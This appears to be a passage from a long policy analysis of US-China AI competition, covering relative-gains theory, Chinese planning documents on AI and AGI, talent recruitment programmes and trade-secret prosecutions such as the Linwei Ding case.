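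Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) grants that technology can shift the balance of power but disputes how. Ding argues that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology widely through its economy, which depends on training large numbers of ordinary engineers. The usual account instead credits inventing the key technologies first and dominating the new industries. Germany led in the science-based chemical industry of the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economic power because it spread machine-based manufacturing more widely. Japan's success in chips and consumer electronics a century later did not make it the leading economy, because the United States put computers to better use across many industries.

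If Ding is right, getting to a new model three months early matters little, and both the hurry and some of the alarm are misplaced. But his theory of diffusion is about how great powers overtake each other, so it assumes a contest and changes what the countries should be trying to do. Analysts disagree about whom this favours. The National Interest thought China would have the advantage in an age of implementation because it had more data, and Anthropic also worries that China will adopt AI faster. Ding thinks China is comparatively weak at spreading new technology. His theory therefore isn't a reason for Americans to relax, though it does suggest putting more effort into training and adoption.

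### Whether the theory would fit any outcome

*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* argues that anarchy can't explain why rivalries come and go, because anarchy has existed for as long as there have been states. This is a strong objection to explanations that rely on anarchy alone. It is weaker against Waltz, whose idea of structure also includes the distribution of power, which has changed enormously since 2000.

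The formula is more open to criticism because it can be made to fit any outcome. An analyst can say that a state's k must have been above 5/3 if it refuses the deal in the example and below 5/3 if it accepts, which explains neither choice. The blog post draws on the political scientist Robert Powell to make the same criticism in general terms, arguing that a theory should explain concern for relative gains rather than assume it. Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) addresses the problem by tying that concern to the states' circumstances, above all to whether they might use force against each other. An unequal gain matters when war is a real possibility, because the state that gained more could use its advantage to defeat the other, but it hardly matters otherwise.

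That addition makes the theory testable. It implies that the United States and China will restrict trade most in goods that would matter in a war, which might well be over Taiwan, and will restrict other trade less. That is roughly what they have done. The two countries traded about $580 billion of goods in 2024, while the US government was blocking sales of the best AI chips. If they had traded those chips freely for years while both expected that they might fight, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

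The theory does worse on details and timing. Waltz expected Japan to acquire nuclear weapons after the Cold War, and it hasn't. The theory also can't explain the change in US policy on the H200 chip. The distribution of power barely changed between Biden's controls and Trump's decision to relax them, so the explanation has to come from domestic politics, as Snyder's criticism would suggest. Beijing's decision to limit imports of the chip is consistent with the theory's claim that a state may refuse a deal that benefits both sides if its rival would gain more, but a government that cared only about its own long-run gains might also have limited imports to protect its chip industry.

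In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz accepted that a theory stops applying when the conditions it assumes have changed. One such change would be a reliable way for each country to check what the other is doing with AI. A common enemy would also change the calculation without ending anarchy, as Lieshout's alliance example shows, and people who expect humans to lose control of superintelligence think AI could become that enemy. Until something like this happens, the two strongest states have reason to compete over AI, whoever governs them. How hard they compete depends on k, which depends partly on what each believes the other intends to do.

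## What the Chinese state says it wants from AI

The second premise of the case is that the Chinese state aims to lead in AI and acts on that aim. Its published plans are some of the best evidence of its intentions. They support this premise fairly well, but give much weaker support to the common American belief that Beijing is trying to build AGI first.

### Which documents count

Major Chinese policies start with the Communist Party. In October 2025, its Central Committee proposed the current five-year plan in *Drawing Up the 15th Five-Year Plan for National Economic and Social Development* (2025), and in March 2026 the national legislature turned the proposal into a more detailed outline. Such plans are among China's most authoritative policy documents and shape budgets, regulation and officials' incentives for years, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a close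 reading of the outline by the newsletter AI Safety in China.

Even so, most of what they contain is not binding. In EUCLERA's English translation, the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* labels each of its 20 main indicators "binding" or "anticipatory". Officials have to meet the binding ones, while the others are what the government expects to happen. The eight binding indicators cover schooling, the environment, grain and energy. None of the 20 measures AI. The closest, the core digital industries' share of GDP, is anticipatory and is expected to rise from 10.5% to 12.5% by 2030.

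In DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Charles Sun of Yale described how vague aims can still influence what companies do. The finance ministry has proposed treating Chinese products as 20% cheaper when government buyers compare bids, and subsidies have reportedly halved the power costs of some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. Companies save money by following the plan, so the government does not have to order them to.

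The State Council, the government's executive, also issues "opinions" that set goals for provincial governments and ministries. Xi's remarks to the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, have great authority, but the public sees only a summary by the state news agency Xinhua. Speeches to foreigners are the weakest evidence of priorities. In *Forging Ahead with Resolve Toward a Bright Future for the Asia-Pacific*, Xi (2026) asked business leaders in Shenzhen on 18 November whether countries should open doors or close them, and work together or against each other. The five-year plan, which Chinese officials have to carry out, describes rivalry between major countries as more intense than ever and calls for officials to secure "strategic initiative in fierce international competition". Xi may well mean both, but where they differ, the plan is the better guide, because misleading the officials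 who carry it out would defeat its purpose.

### From the 2017 plan to "AI Plus"

The aim that Americans quote most often comes from China's State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). The plan set out three steps, each with a minimum size for the industry:

| By | Aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep in step with the advanced level worldwide | 150 billion yuan | 1 trillion yuan |
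| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and applications | 400 billion yuan | 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Reach world-leading levels in theory, technology and applications | 1 trillion yuan | 10 trillion yuan |

The last step would make China "the world's primary AI innovation center". The State Council called AI a new focus of international competition and wanted China to build a first-mover advantage. It also admitted that China lacked high-end chips, major original results in basic theory and enough leading researchers. The targets for the core industry imply growth of roughly 20% a year, which is ambitious, but they are industrial targets. In March 2026 the head of China's planning agency was still projecting the final figure, more than 10 trillion yuan of AI-related output by 2030.

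This plan leaves little doubt that Beijing already wanted to lead in AI five years before ChatGPT came out. It is a weaker guide to what Beijing wants from frontier models, because the successes it could cite in 2017 were in voice and image recognition.

Xi returned to the subject on 25 April 2025, at the Politburo's second study session on AI (the first was in 2018). At a study session, an expert lectures the leadership on one topic and Xi then speaks. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises his remarks. To "win superiority in the field of AI", Xi said, China needed breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools, and had to master high-end chips and basic software so that it controlled its own supply. He told the leadership to face the gaps and redouble its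 efforts. But he also wanted AI work to be strongly oriented toward applications, with companies in the lead, and the summary does not mention AGI. He warned of unprecedented risks that called for early-warning and emergency systems.

Xinhua's Chinese headline put self-reliance first and applications second. Its headline for foreign readers, *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), omitted both, although the article mentioned self-reliance.

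Four months later, China's State Council issued *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called the "AI Plus" opinions, which set numerical targets for applying AI. The document covers science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, government and international cooperation. The goal is for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and for China to become a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035.

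The State Council's 90% target for 2030 covers AI agents and devices, including AI-equipped phones, computers, cars and wearables. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) described it more broadly, as a goal to integrate AI across 90% of the economy. The State Council does not define the rate, so China might come close to meeting the target if nearly everyone replaced an old phone with an AI-equipped one. For AI models, the State Council's opinions call for research along several technical paths and more efficient training. They also ask universities to consider giving students credit for contributions to open-source software.

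### The new five-year plan

AI features much more heavily in China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 than in the previous one. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. AI Safety in China counted 30, so the number evidently depends on what qualifies as a mention. One chapter is devoted to computing power, algorithms and data. Another extends AI Plus through the economy in order to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications". Paul Triolo of the Asia Society called AI the organising logic of a broad industrial transformation.

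Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) nonetheless found the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued". This is partly because the plan's most urgent language is about other technologies. The planners promise "unconventional measures" in a section on winning the battle for key technologies, which lists integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI comes in the next section, with quantum technology, biotechnology and new energy, where the planners offer steady support and call for stronger "strategic technology deployment".

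The plan's general aim for science is for China to secure "a leading or co-leading position" in more fields, which is also more modest than the plan's reputation suggests. Chorzempa compared the plan with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which has a more sweeping stated aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". He found that both governments see AI as crucial to strategic competition and want to speed up its development and use.

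### Half a sentence on general AI

The plan mentions general AI once, in a passage on algorithms. In EUCLERA's translation, it pairs innovation in AI agents, robotics and related fields with "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the Chinese sentence, which has the verb "explore" but no word for "actively". Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* treats "explore" as a hedge. Beijing may doubt that ever larger models are the only route to general AI, or it may not want to tie national strategy to a disputed idea.

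The noun is ambiguous too, since *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean AGI or "general-purpose AI", a system that does many tasks instead of one. The Politburo used the phrase at a meeting in spring 2023. A few months later, an article in the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, referred to the meeting, contrasted the phrase with specialised AI, and said that general systems were at an early stage. The newsletter ChinaTalk recounts this in an early 2025 staged debate between a Believer and a Skeptic on whether China is racing to AGI. Official media often explain the leadership's terms, so the article is good evidence for the more modest reading, general-purpose AI, though it is now three years old.

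A second passage in the plan has attracted less attention but uses a stronger verb. Under brain science, the planners want to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". People who believe the race is real could reasonably cite this, but the same entry also covers research on brain diseases, and the list it belongs to includes deep-sea drilling and a station on the Moon.

Johanna Costigan, who co-edited the DigiChina forum, noticed that the annual government work report, published at the same time as the plan, did not mention AGI. She concluded that Beijing considers AGI worth researching over several years but not urgent. Her interpretation fits the wording better than treating the phrase as meaningless or as the announcement of a race.

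### The evidence that Beijing wants AGI

The CSET study *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) calls AGI a national goal of China and says that China and the United States are racing to build it. Its main evidence is two projects in Wuhan, an inland city with a large technology zone. In 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and the zone announced a platform for AGI under Chinese control. In November 2022 a group led by Peking University opened an institute nearby to build a "large-scale social simulator", which models the interactions of millions of people in a virtual city.

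The simulator is meant to help officials govern and to make AI more intelligent. Zhu Songchun, the institute's chief scientist and a former professor at UCLA, thinks general intelligence requires "embodiment". In his view, an AI should act in an environment and learn from the results, guided by values its makers have given it, instead of learning from a fixed set of texts. In January 2025, China's main science-funding body included such simulations in a guide to AGI research.

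This is solid evidence that the state funds what the recipients call AGI research. It doesn't show that the leadership expects AGI soon, and the effort looks small. Hannas and colleagues give the capacity of Wuhan's AI computing centre as 400 petaflops in September 2024. One Nvidia H100 delivers about one petaflop at the precision commonly used for training, so the centre had the power of about 400 H100s if its capacity was measured at the same precision. The leading American laboratories were by then using clusters of 100,000 chips. Zhu would answer that his approach needs far less computing, and if it works, these comparisons are misleading. But the Chinese models that come closest to the American frontier are large language models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and other companies.

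Several of those companies do want AGI and say so. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, calls it "our destination". Moonshot's Yang Zhilin has called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, calls it the company's ultimate goal. But Baidu's Robin Li says that today's best AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there.

The founders speak for their companies, and it is unclear how far the state shares their aim. Liang met Premier Li Qiang and Xi within weeks of DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025. But the government work report that followed promised wider use of large models and more AI-enabled phones and computers, which would have disappointed anyone lobbying for AGI. Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, is closer to the leadership. He wrote in the People's Daily in February 2025 that the world was moving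 from weak AI to strong AI, and that AI was the commanding height in competition between great powers. His article is probably the best evidence from inside the system for those who believe the race is real, though it is one adviser's opinion.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's claim that the two leaders agreed at their September 2026 summit to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Even if Xi did agree, a new name for the whole technology is not evidence of what China is trying to build.

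### The sceptics, and where the money goes

Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI as a general-purpose technology that will speed up manufacturing, medicine, science and public services, and that AGI is not their goal. He sees them running several races at once, in efficiency, adoption and robotics. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* likewise calls the idea of a two-country race to AGI powerful but misleading, arguing that Beijing is focused on long-term development while Silicon Valley pursues superintelligence. ChinaTalk judged the Skeptic the winner of its debate, mainly because it found no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI within years.

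State spending points the same way. After the 2017 plan, Beijing's much-publicised AI "megaproject" received about $300 million, which went to dozens of small research projects. The third round of the state's chip fund was $47 billion, more than 150 times as much. The comparison isn't entirely fair because AI needs chips, though chips also have many other uses. Chan describes a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to make the chip supply chain largely self-sufficient, but no equivalent for AGI. Chinese chips had 41% of the domestic AI chip market in 2025, where Nvidia had held 90% or more not long before.

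The largest sums for AI itself are spread across many technologies. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of financing over five years, or about $28 billion a year, in loans, equity, bonds, leasing and insurance. It covers AI models, robotics, new materials, biomanufacturing and drones. Stargate, the American data-centre venture for OpenAI, was meant to spend $100 billion a year on computing alone. Robotics is also a main target of a new $138 billion state venture capital fund. The industry ministry did name AGI in a funding round, but the projects were for data centres with 1,024 graphics chips each, and the same round covered the metaverse.

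The Believer in ChinaTalk's debate plausibly replies that export controls have denied China the chips it needs to build giant clusters. The Skeptic answers that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024 and scattered them across small, underused data centres. Beijing's later decision to limit imports of Nvidia's H200 supports the Skeptic. A government that believed AGI was two or three years away, and that the first country to reach it would win everything, would have bought every H200 it could. Beijing chose future independence over present computing power. A government that wants to build AGI on Chinese chips in the 2030s could make the same choice, so the decision is much stronger evidence against a sprint than against an ambition to build AGI.

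ChinaTalk said it would change its mind if it saw a radical concentration of resources together with a change in public tone. The tone of the new five-year plan is slightly different. The plan also promises feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" AI computing clusters. These studies could be the start of such a concentration, but a government conducts feasibility studies before it decides whether to go ahead.

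Beijing could decide quickly. Trivium China observed that the plan already included AI agents, which had become popular only a few months before it came out. If an American laboratory built what was plainly AGI, the plan's current half sentence on AGI would be a poor guide to Beijing's response.

### Wanting to lead and racing

China has domestic reasons to want AI, so its aim of becoming the world's primary centre of AI innovation doesn't show that it is racing the United States. According to VandeHei, China's population has fallen for four years in a row, its over-60 population is nearly as large as the entire US population, and youth unemployment is about 19%. A government with those problems would want robots and cheap medical advice even without a rival. Language about leading is also routine in Chinese planning, and the 2026 plan uses it for science and technology in general.

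A better test is whether China changes what it does in response to the United States. In chips it clearly does, as a structural realist would expect. Chan traces the drive for self-sufficiency back decades but says two waves of American controls, under Trump and then Biden, sharply accelerated it. Triolo notes that the previous five-year plan came before most of the chip controls and treated semiconductors as part of ordinary modernisation, while the new one focuses much more on security and bottlenecks.

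Outside chips, it is harder to find China responding to the United States. The AI Plus targets are set against China's own past adoption, not American adoption. Beijing has also been willing to accept delays with frontier models. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot in March 2023, then waited months for the regulator to finish its rules and grant a licence. Xi's call to "win superiority" is still about relative position, and his order to redouble efforts is about catching up, so the competition is not only in chips. But the documents describe a country trying to become strong and independent across all of AI, and they set no deadline for building a particular system before anyone else.

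That is enough to support the second premise, which concerns leadership in AI and does not mention AGI. The argument that America must hurry because Beijing is racing to build AGI needs other support, either from what Chinese companies want or from what Beijing might do later.

### Beijing's denial

Chinese officials say they are not racing. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the Party's science and technology commission, has said that China will not "engage in unrestrained international competition". *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), published in the state magazine Beijing Review after the September summit, argues that the metaphor hides how much AI depends on knowledge and supply chains that cross borders. Like American critics of the race frame, it also argues that the metaphor serves companies' interests and can become self-fulfilling. Its author, Edemilson Paraná, is an outside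 contributor, so the essay shows what Beijing is willing to publish but is not a policy statement.

Denials like these are weak evidence, because Beijing would have reason to issue them either way, to avoid alarming Washington into tighter controls if it is racing or to correct the record if it is not. If a racing state would deny it 90% of the time and a state that was not racing would deny it 95% of the time, someone who started with even odds should put the chance that China is not racing at 51% after hearing the denial. The H200 decision and the chip fund deserve far more weight, because they required Beijing to give something up.

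The denials are also narrower than they seem. Ding rejects only *unrestrained* competition. According to Beijing Review, Xi and Trump agreed at the summit that their countries should use their respective strengths instead of guarding against each other. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) says the meeting started a formal dialogue on AI but left the competition over technology unresolved. Paraná himself accepts that there is "a real technological rivalry" and thinks AI has become too important to both countries for the competition to soften.

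## Talent recruitment and espionage prosecutions as evidence of intent

Recruiting scientists abroad costs a government money, and stealing technology exposes its companies to prosecution and sanctions, so both could be better evidence of Beijing's aims than its denials are. American officials often present recruitment and theft as parts of one campaign to overtake the United States. But most recruitment is legal, and in the best-known theft of AI technology, a judge ruled that prosecutors had not proved intent to help the Chinese government.

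### How talent programmes work

A talent programme is a government scheme that pays scientists and engineers to move to a country or work there for part of the year. China's most famous is the Thousand Talents Plan, which the Communist Party's Organization Department launched in 2008, mainly to bring back Chinese researchers who had gone abroad. In 2019 a US Senate subcommittee reported that China had about 200 talent programmes and that Thousand Talents alone had recruited more than 7,000 people by 2017. Ministries, provinces and city districts run other programmes.

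A full-time recruit to the main programme received a one-off payment of 1 million yuan, about $150,000, plus research money. Young Thousand Talents, the branch for scientists under 40, offered 500,000 yuan and a research grant of 1 million to 3 million yuan. The university or company that hired the recruit usually paid the salary.

Senior recruits could get much more. Wuhan University of Technology promised the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber up to $50,000 a month, about $150,000 for living expenses and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory. In return, he was to work for the university at least nine months a year, and his duties included training its students and applying for patents and publishing in its name. Some contracts the Senate subcommittee obtained also required recruits to keep the terms secret or sign over their intellectual property. American officials worry more about terms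 like these than about the money, because the terms can give a Chinese institution a claim on research that American taxpayers have already paid for.

The programmes became less visible once the FBI began investigating recruits. In September 2018 China's main science-funding body told staff to keep the name "Thousand Talents" out of written notices. In August 2023 Reuters reported that a successor called Qiming, run by the industry ministry, was recruiting in sensitive fields such as semiconductors and did not publish the names of those it chose. It offered housing subsidies and typical signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Recruits whose names came out could lose American grants or face an investigation, so the secrecy is less incriminating than it looks. But because of it, nobody outside the Chinese government has had a reliable count of recruits since about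 2018.

### From a job offer to economic espionage

Taking a job in China is legal, even if the Chinese state pays for it. But a 2022 law requires scientists with US government grants to certify that they do not belong to a "malign" talent programme, which broadly means one backed by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

Hiding a Chinese contract from a funder or an investigator can be a crime even if no technology is transferred. In December 2021 a jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of tax offences and of lying about his links to Thousand Talents, a Chinese recruitment programme, but prosecutors did not charge him with passing on secrets. He spent two days in jail and six months confined to his home, and in 2025 he took a post at a Tsinghua University campus in Shenzhen.

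Theft of a trade secret carries up to ten years in prison for each count and requires the thief to know that the theft will hurt the owner and benefit someone else (Congressional Research Service, 2012). Economic espionage carries up to fifteen years. It is the theft of a trade secret by someone "intending or knowing that the offense will benefit any foreign government" or a foreign "instrumentality" or agent (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Economic espionage*, 2021). An instrumentality is any body that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors, so this includes state-owned companies but not ordinary private ones.

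A person can be convicted of economic espionage without being a spy. Xiaoqing Zheng, a former General Electric engineer, was convicted of conspiring to commit it after seeking money and partners from Chinese government bodies for his own turbine businesses. He appealed on the ground that no government had organised the scheme. The Second Circuit upheld the conviction in *United States v. Zheng* (2024), and Midpage's *United States v. Zheng* summarises the court's holding that the law requires only an intent to benefit the foreign state. The Justice Department's *Fiber Laser Expert Convicted by Federal Jury of Economic Espionage* describes an engineer with an equally plain profit motive, who wanted to use stolen defence research to start a business in China.

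A conviction is limited evidence for the second premise, which is about the Chinese state's intent, because the jury decides what the thief intended. A few cases do show the state's involvement. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, tried to get an American company's jet-engine technology by inviting its engineers to China to give talks. In 2022 a court sentenced him to 20 years in prison. No American court has yet convicted a Chinese intelligence officer of trying to get an AI laboratory's technology in this way.

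### The Linwei Ding case

The Wire China closely followed the trial of Linwei Ding, who was born in China, took a master's degree in California and joined Google in 2019. He worked on clustering, which links thousands of chips to train one large model. In May 2022 Ding had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up looking for a chief technology officer, and that month he began taking Google's files. He pasted text and screenshots into the notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Pasting removed labels that Google's monitoring software relied on.

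By April 2023 Ding had uploaded 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors said 105 of the documents contained trade secrets, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says the secrets covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. These are methods for building and running compute, the area where China is furthest behind.

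Rongshu hired Ding at about $14,000 a month. He left Rongshu in April 2023 and founded his own company, Zhisuan, while still employed by Google. Prosecutors said that, to get into a start-up programme run by the Chinese investment firm MiraclePlus, he invented a reference from a Google vice-president who had never met him. That autumn he looked for partners with government links. He reported that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, was ready to help invest 10 million yuan, and he listed the state-owned supercomputing company Sugon as a prospective customer.

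Around early December Ding applied to a talent programme run by Shanghai's Xuhui district. He said in his application that he would help China to have computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". He had made the last upload he was charged over more than seven months earlier, so the application can't have prompted the theft, although the prospect of government support might have.

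A Google investigator questioned Ding by video on 8 December about some other uploads, without realising that he was in China. Ding signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case. Three weeks later, someone told Google that Ding had advertised on stage in Beijing that he could copy its computing platform. FBI agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing.

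Prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft in March 2024. In February 2025 they raised this to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), the defence argued that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. In January 2026 the jury took less than three hours to convict him on all 14 counts. An FBI official said he had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, described the case the same way.

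In June, Judge Vince Chhabria upheld Ding's theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and his company, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). In August, he threw out all seven espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

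The problem was that Ding had finished uploading in April 2023, while the evidence of his dealings with Chinese state bodies came from that autumn. Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer the earlier intent from the later conduct, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors pointed out that Ding had downloaded the files to his own computer in December, when he was already seeking state-owned partners. Chhabria replied that they had not presented the download to the jury as a theft. The acquittal therefore depended partly on how prosecutors argued their case, and it doesn't mean the Chinese state had no interest in what Ding knew.

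On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Miller reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today (2026) reports $25,000. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related investment entities (China Money Network, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*, 2026). The law behind the sanctions covers those who take part in or benefit from a significant theft, so the government did not have to prove any link to the Chinese state.

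Ding's career before the theft doesn't suggest a state operation. An ordinary recruiter put him in touch with six Chinese companies in 2021 and early 2022, with little success, and one thought he had too little experience with graphics chips. Several of China's best-known venture capital firms later declined to invest in his project with Rongshu. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The case does show a market for skills like Ding's. He told investors about Beijing's policies favouring AI because he expected those policies to make his skills valuable, and state-owned companies were willing to meet him.

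### Other cases

Engineers also steal from American companies to benefit other American companies. Anthony Levandowski, who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, left to found a company that Uber then bought. He pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret and in 2020 received an 18-month prison sentence, longer than Ding's, but Donald Trump pardoned him before he served it. His case was otherwise much like Ding's, and no foreign government was involved.

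A more recent case at OpenAI has no apparent link to China. According to *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026), a former engineer there is due to stand trial on 20 January, accused of hiding a recorder in a room where executives met. When prosecutors asked a judge to keep the engineer in custody, the foreign ties they cited were to Saudi Arabia (Law360, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*). Prosecutors have not yet proved the allegations in court.

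Huawei, which makes China's leading AI chip, is a stronger case for those who see a pattern. On 24 November 2026, a Brooklyn jury convicted it on 10 of 12 counts, including conspiracy to steal trade secrets, but acquitted it of racketeering, the charge that would have made the whole company a criminal enterprise. *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026) reports the verdict and Huawei's plan to appeal. The alleged thefts included source code from Cisco's routers and part of a robot that T-Mobile used to test phones (Frank, 2026, *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*). None of it was AI technology. The verdict shows that a company central to China's AI plans was willing to steal to catch up in telecoms, but it doesn't settle whether anyone in government asked it to.

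Prosecutors came closest to accusing the Chinese state in a case about titanium dioxide, a white pigment. They alleged that in the early 1990s Chinese officials had made efficient production of the pigment a priority, and that officials had enlisted Walter Liew, a Californian engineer, to obtain DuPont's process. Liew signed contracts worth about $28 million with the state-owned Pangang Group and was sentenced to 15 years in prison. The government dropped its case against Pangang on 13 July 2026, a week into the trial, without giving a reason, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. If the allegations are true, Beijing was willing to organise theft even in an industry where nobody would say there was a race.

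### The China Initiative

The Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage, from November 2018 to February 2022. The department never published a full list of cases, so journalists at *MIT Technology Review* built one. By December 2021 they had found 77 cases with 148 defendants. About a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or been convicted, and many of the others were still awaiting trial or were outside the country. Only 19 cases involved charges of trade-secret theft or economic espionage. Another 23 were about research integrity, mostly against scientists accused of hiding ties to China. Nearly nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage.

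The cases against academics went badly for prosecutors. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in 2021. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022, and in 2024 an appeals court overturned the last remaining conviction of Franklin Tao of the University of Kansas. Most of these defendants were accused of paperwork violations, so even convicting all of them would have been little evidence of theft.

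Prosecutions are a poor measure of how much theft occurs, because they record only what investigators noticed and prosecutors chose to charge. Google logs about 3 trillion data points a day on its staff, but it needed an outside tip to catch Ding, who was advertising its technology in public. More careful thieves have presumably escaped. But investigators who focus on Chinese scientists will also find more Chinese offenders than they would if they scrutinized everyone equally. Judge Chhabria said in 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the Ding case had another country been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. The number of cases could therefore understate the amount of Chinese theft while overstating China's share of all theft.

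### Where the researchers go

Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang evaluated the Young Thousand Talents programme in the journal *Science* in January 2023. They compared early recruits with similar Chinese scientists who had stayed abroad. The programme had attracted very good researchers but mostly not the very best, who tended to turn its offers down. After returning, the recruits published about 28% more papers than their peers abroad. Most of the gain was in papers that listed them as last author, as the head of a laboratory usually is, and Shi, Liu and Wang attributed the gain to larger budgets and teams. The recruits evidently did well because China gave them the means to run their own laboratories, which is an ordinary way to build a country's science. The study covered many fields and doesn't show how well the programme worked in AI.

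American prosecutions may have helped China's recruiters. *Caught in the crossfire*, a 2023 PNAS paper by Yu Xie and colleagues, tracked scientists of Chinese descent through the addresses on their papers. The number who left the United States rose from about 900 in 2010 to about 2,600 in 2021, and the share of them going to China rose from 48% to 67%. The paper also reports a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities, of whom 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Worried people may have been more likely to answer the survey, and departures were already rising before the China Initiative began in 2018, when Chinese universities were growing richer. The study is therefore good evidence that many of these scientists were afraid, but weaker evidence that the initiative caused the departures.

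During the red scare of the 1950s, American officials drove away the rocket engineer Qian Xuesen by accusing him of being a communist. He went back to China and led the development of its first missiles and satellite. When an employee of Zhisuan compared their venture to Qian's return, Ding replied, "Haha let's stop this topic right here".

China's growth in AI talent owes more to people who never left than to those recruited from abroad. The think tank MacroPolo studied roughly the top fifth of researchers with papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of this group working in China rose from 11% to 28%, while the share working in the United States fell from 59% to 42%. In 2022, 47% had earned their first degree in China. Among the top 2%, however, 57% worked in the United States and only 12% in China.

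Few Chinese AI researchers already in America have gone home. A Carnegie Endowment study followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at one in 2025. This doesn't contradict the PNAS results, which cover all of science, but it suggests that departures have played a small role in AI. DeepSeek's staffing is consistent with this. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 of its researchers in 2025 and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China, and only about a quarter had ever had an American affiliation.

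Beijing now also tries to keep AI talent at home. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. *The Information* reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. According to the *Journal*, officials feared that travellers might reveal secrets, or that the United States might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. The second fear has a basis, since Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief at Washington's request in 2018.

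### Overtaking or developing

A government that wanted to overtake the United States in AI would certainly recruit scientists abroad, but so would one that wanted only to become richer and less dependent on imports, and many do. After the Second World War the United States brought over more than 1,500 German scientists and engineers, and in 2025 the European Union set aside €500 million to attract researchers from elsewhere. Thousand Talents began nine years before Beijing's national AI plan and covered every branch of science. China's programmes are unusual in their scale and some of their contract terms.

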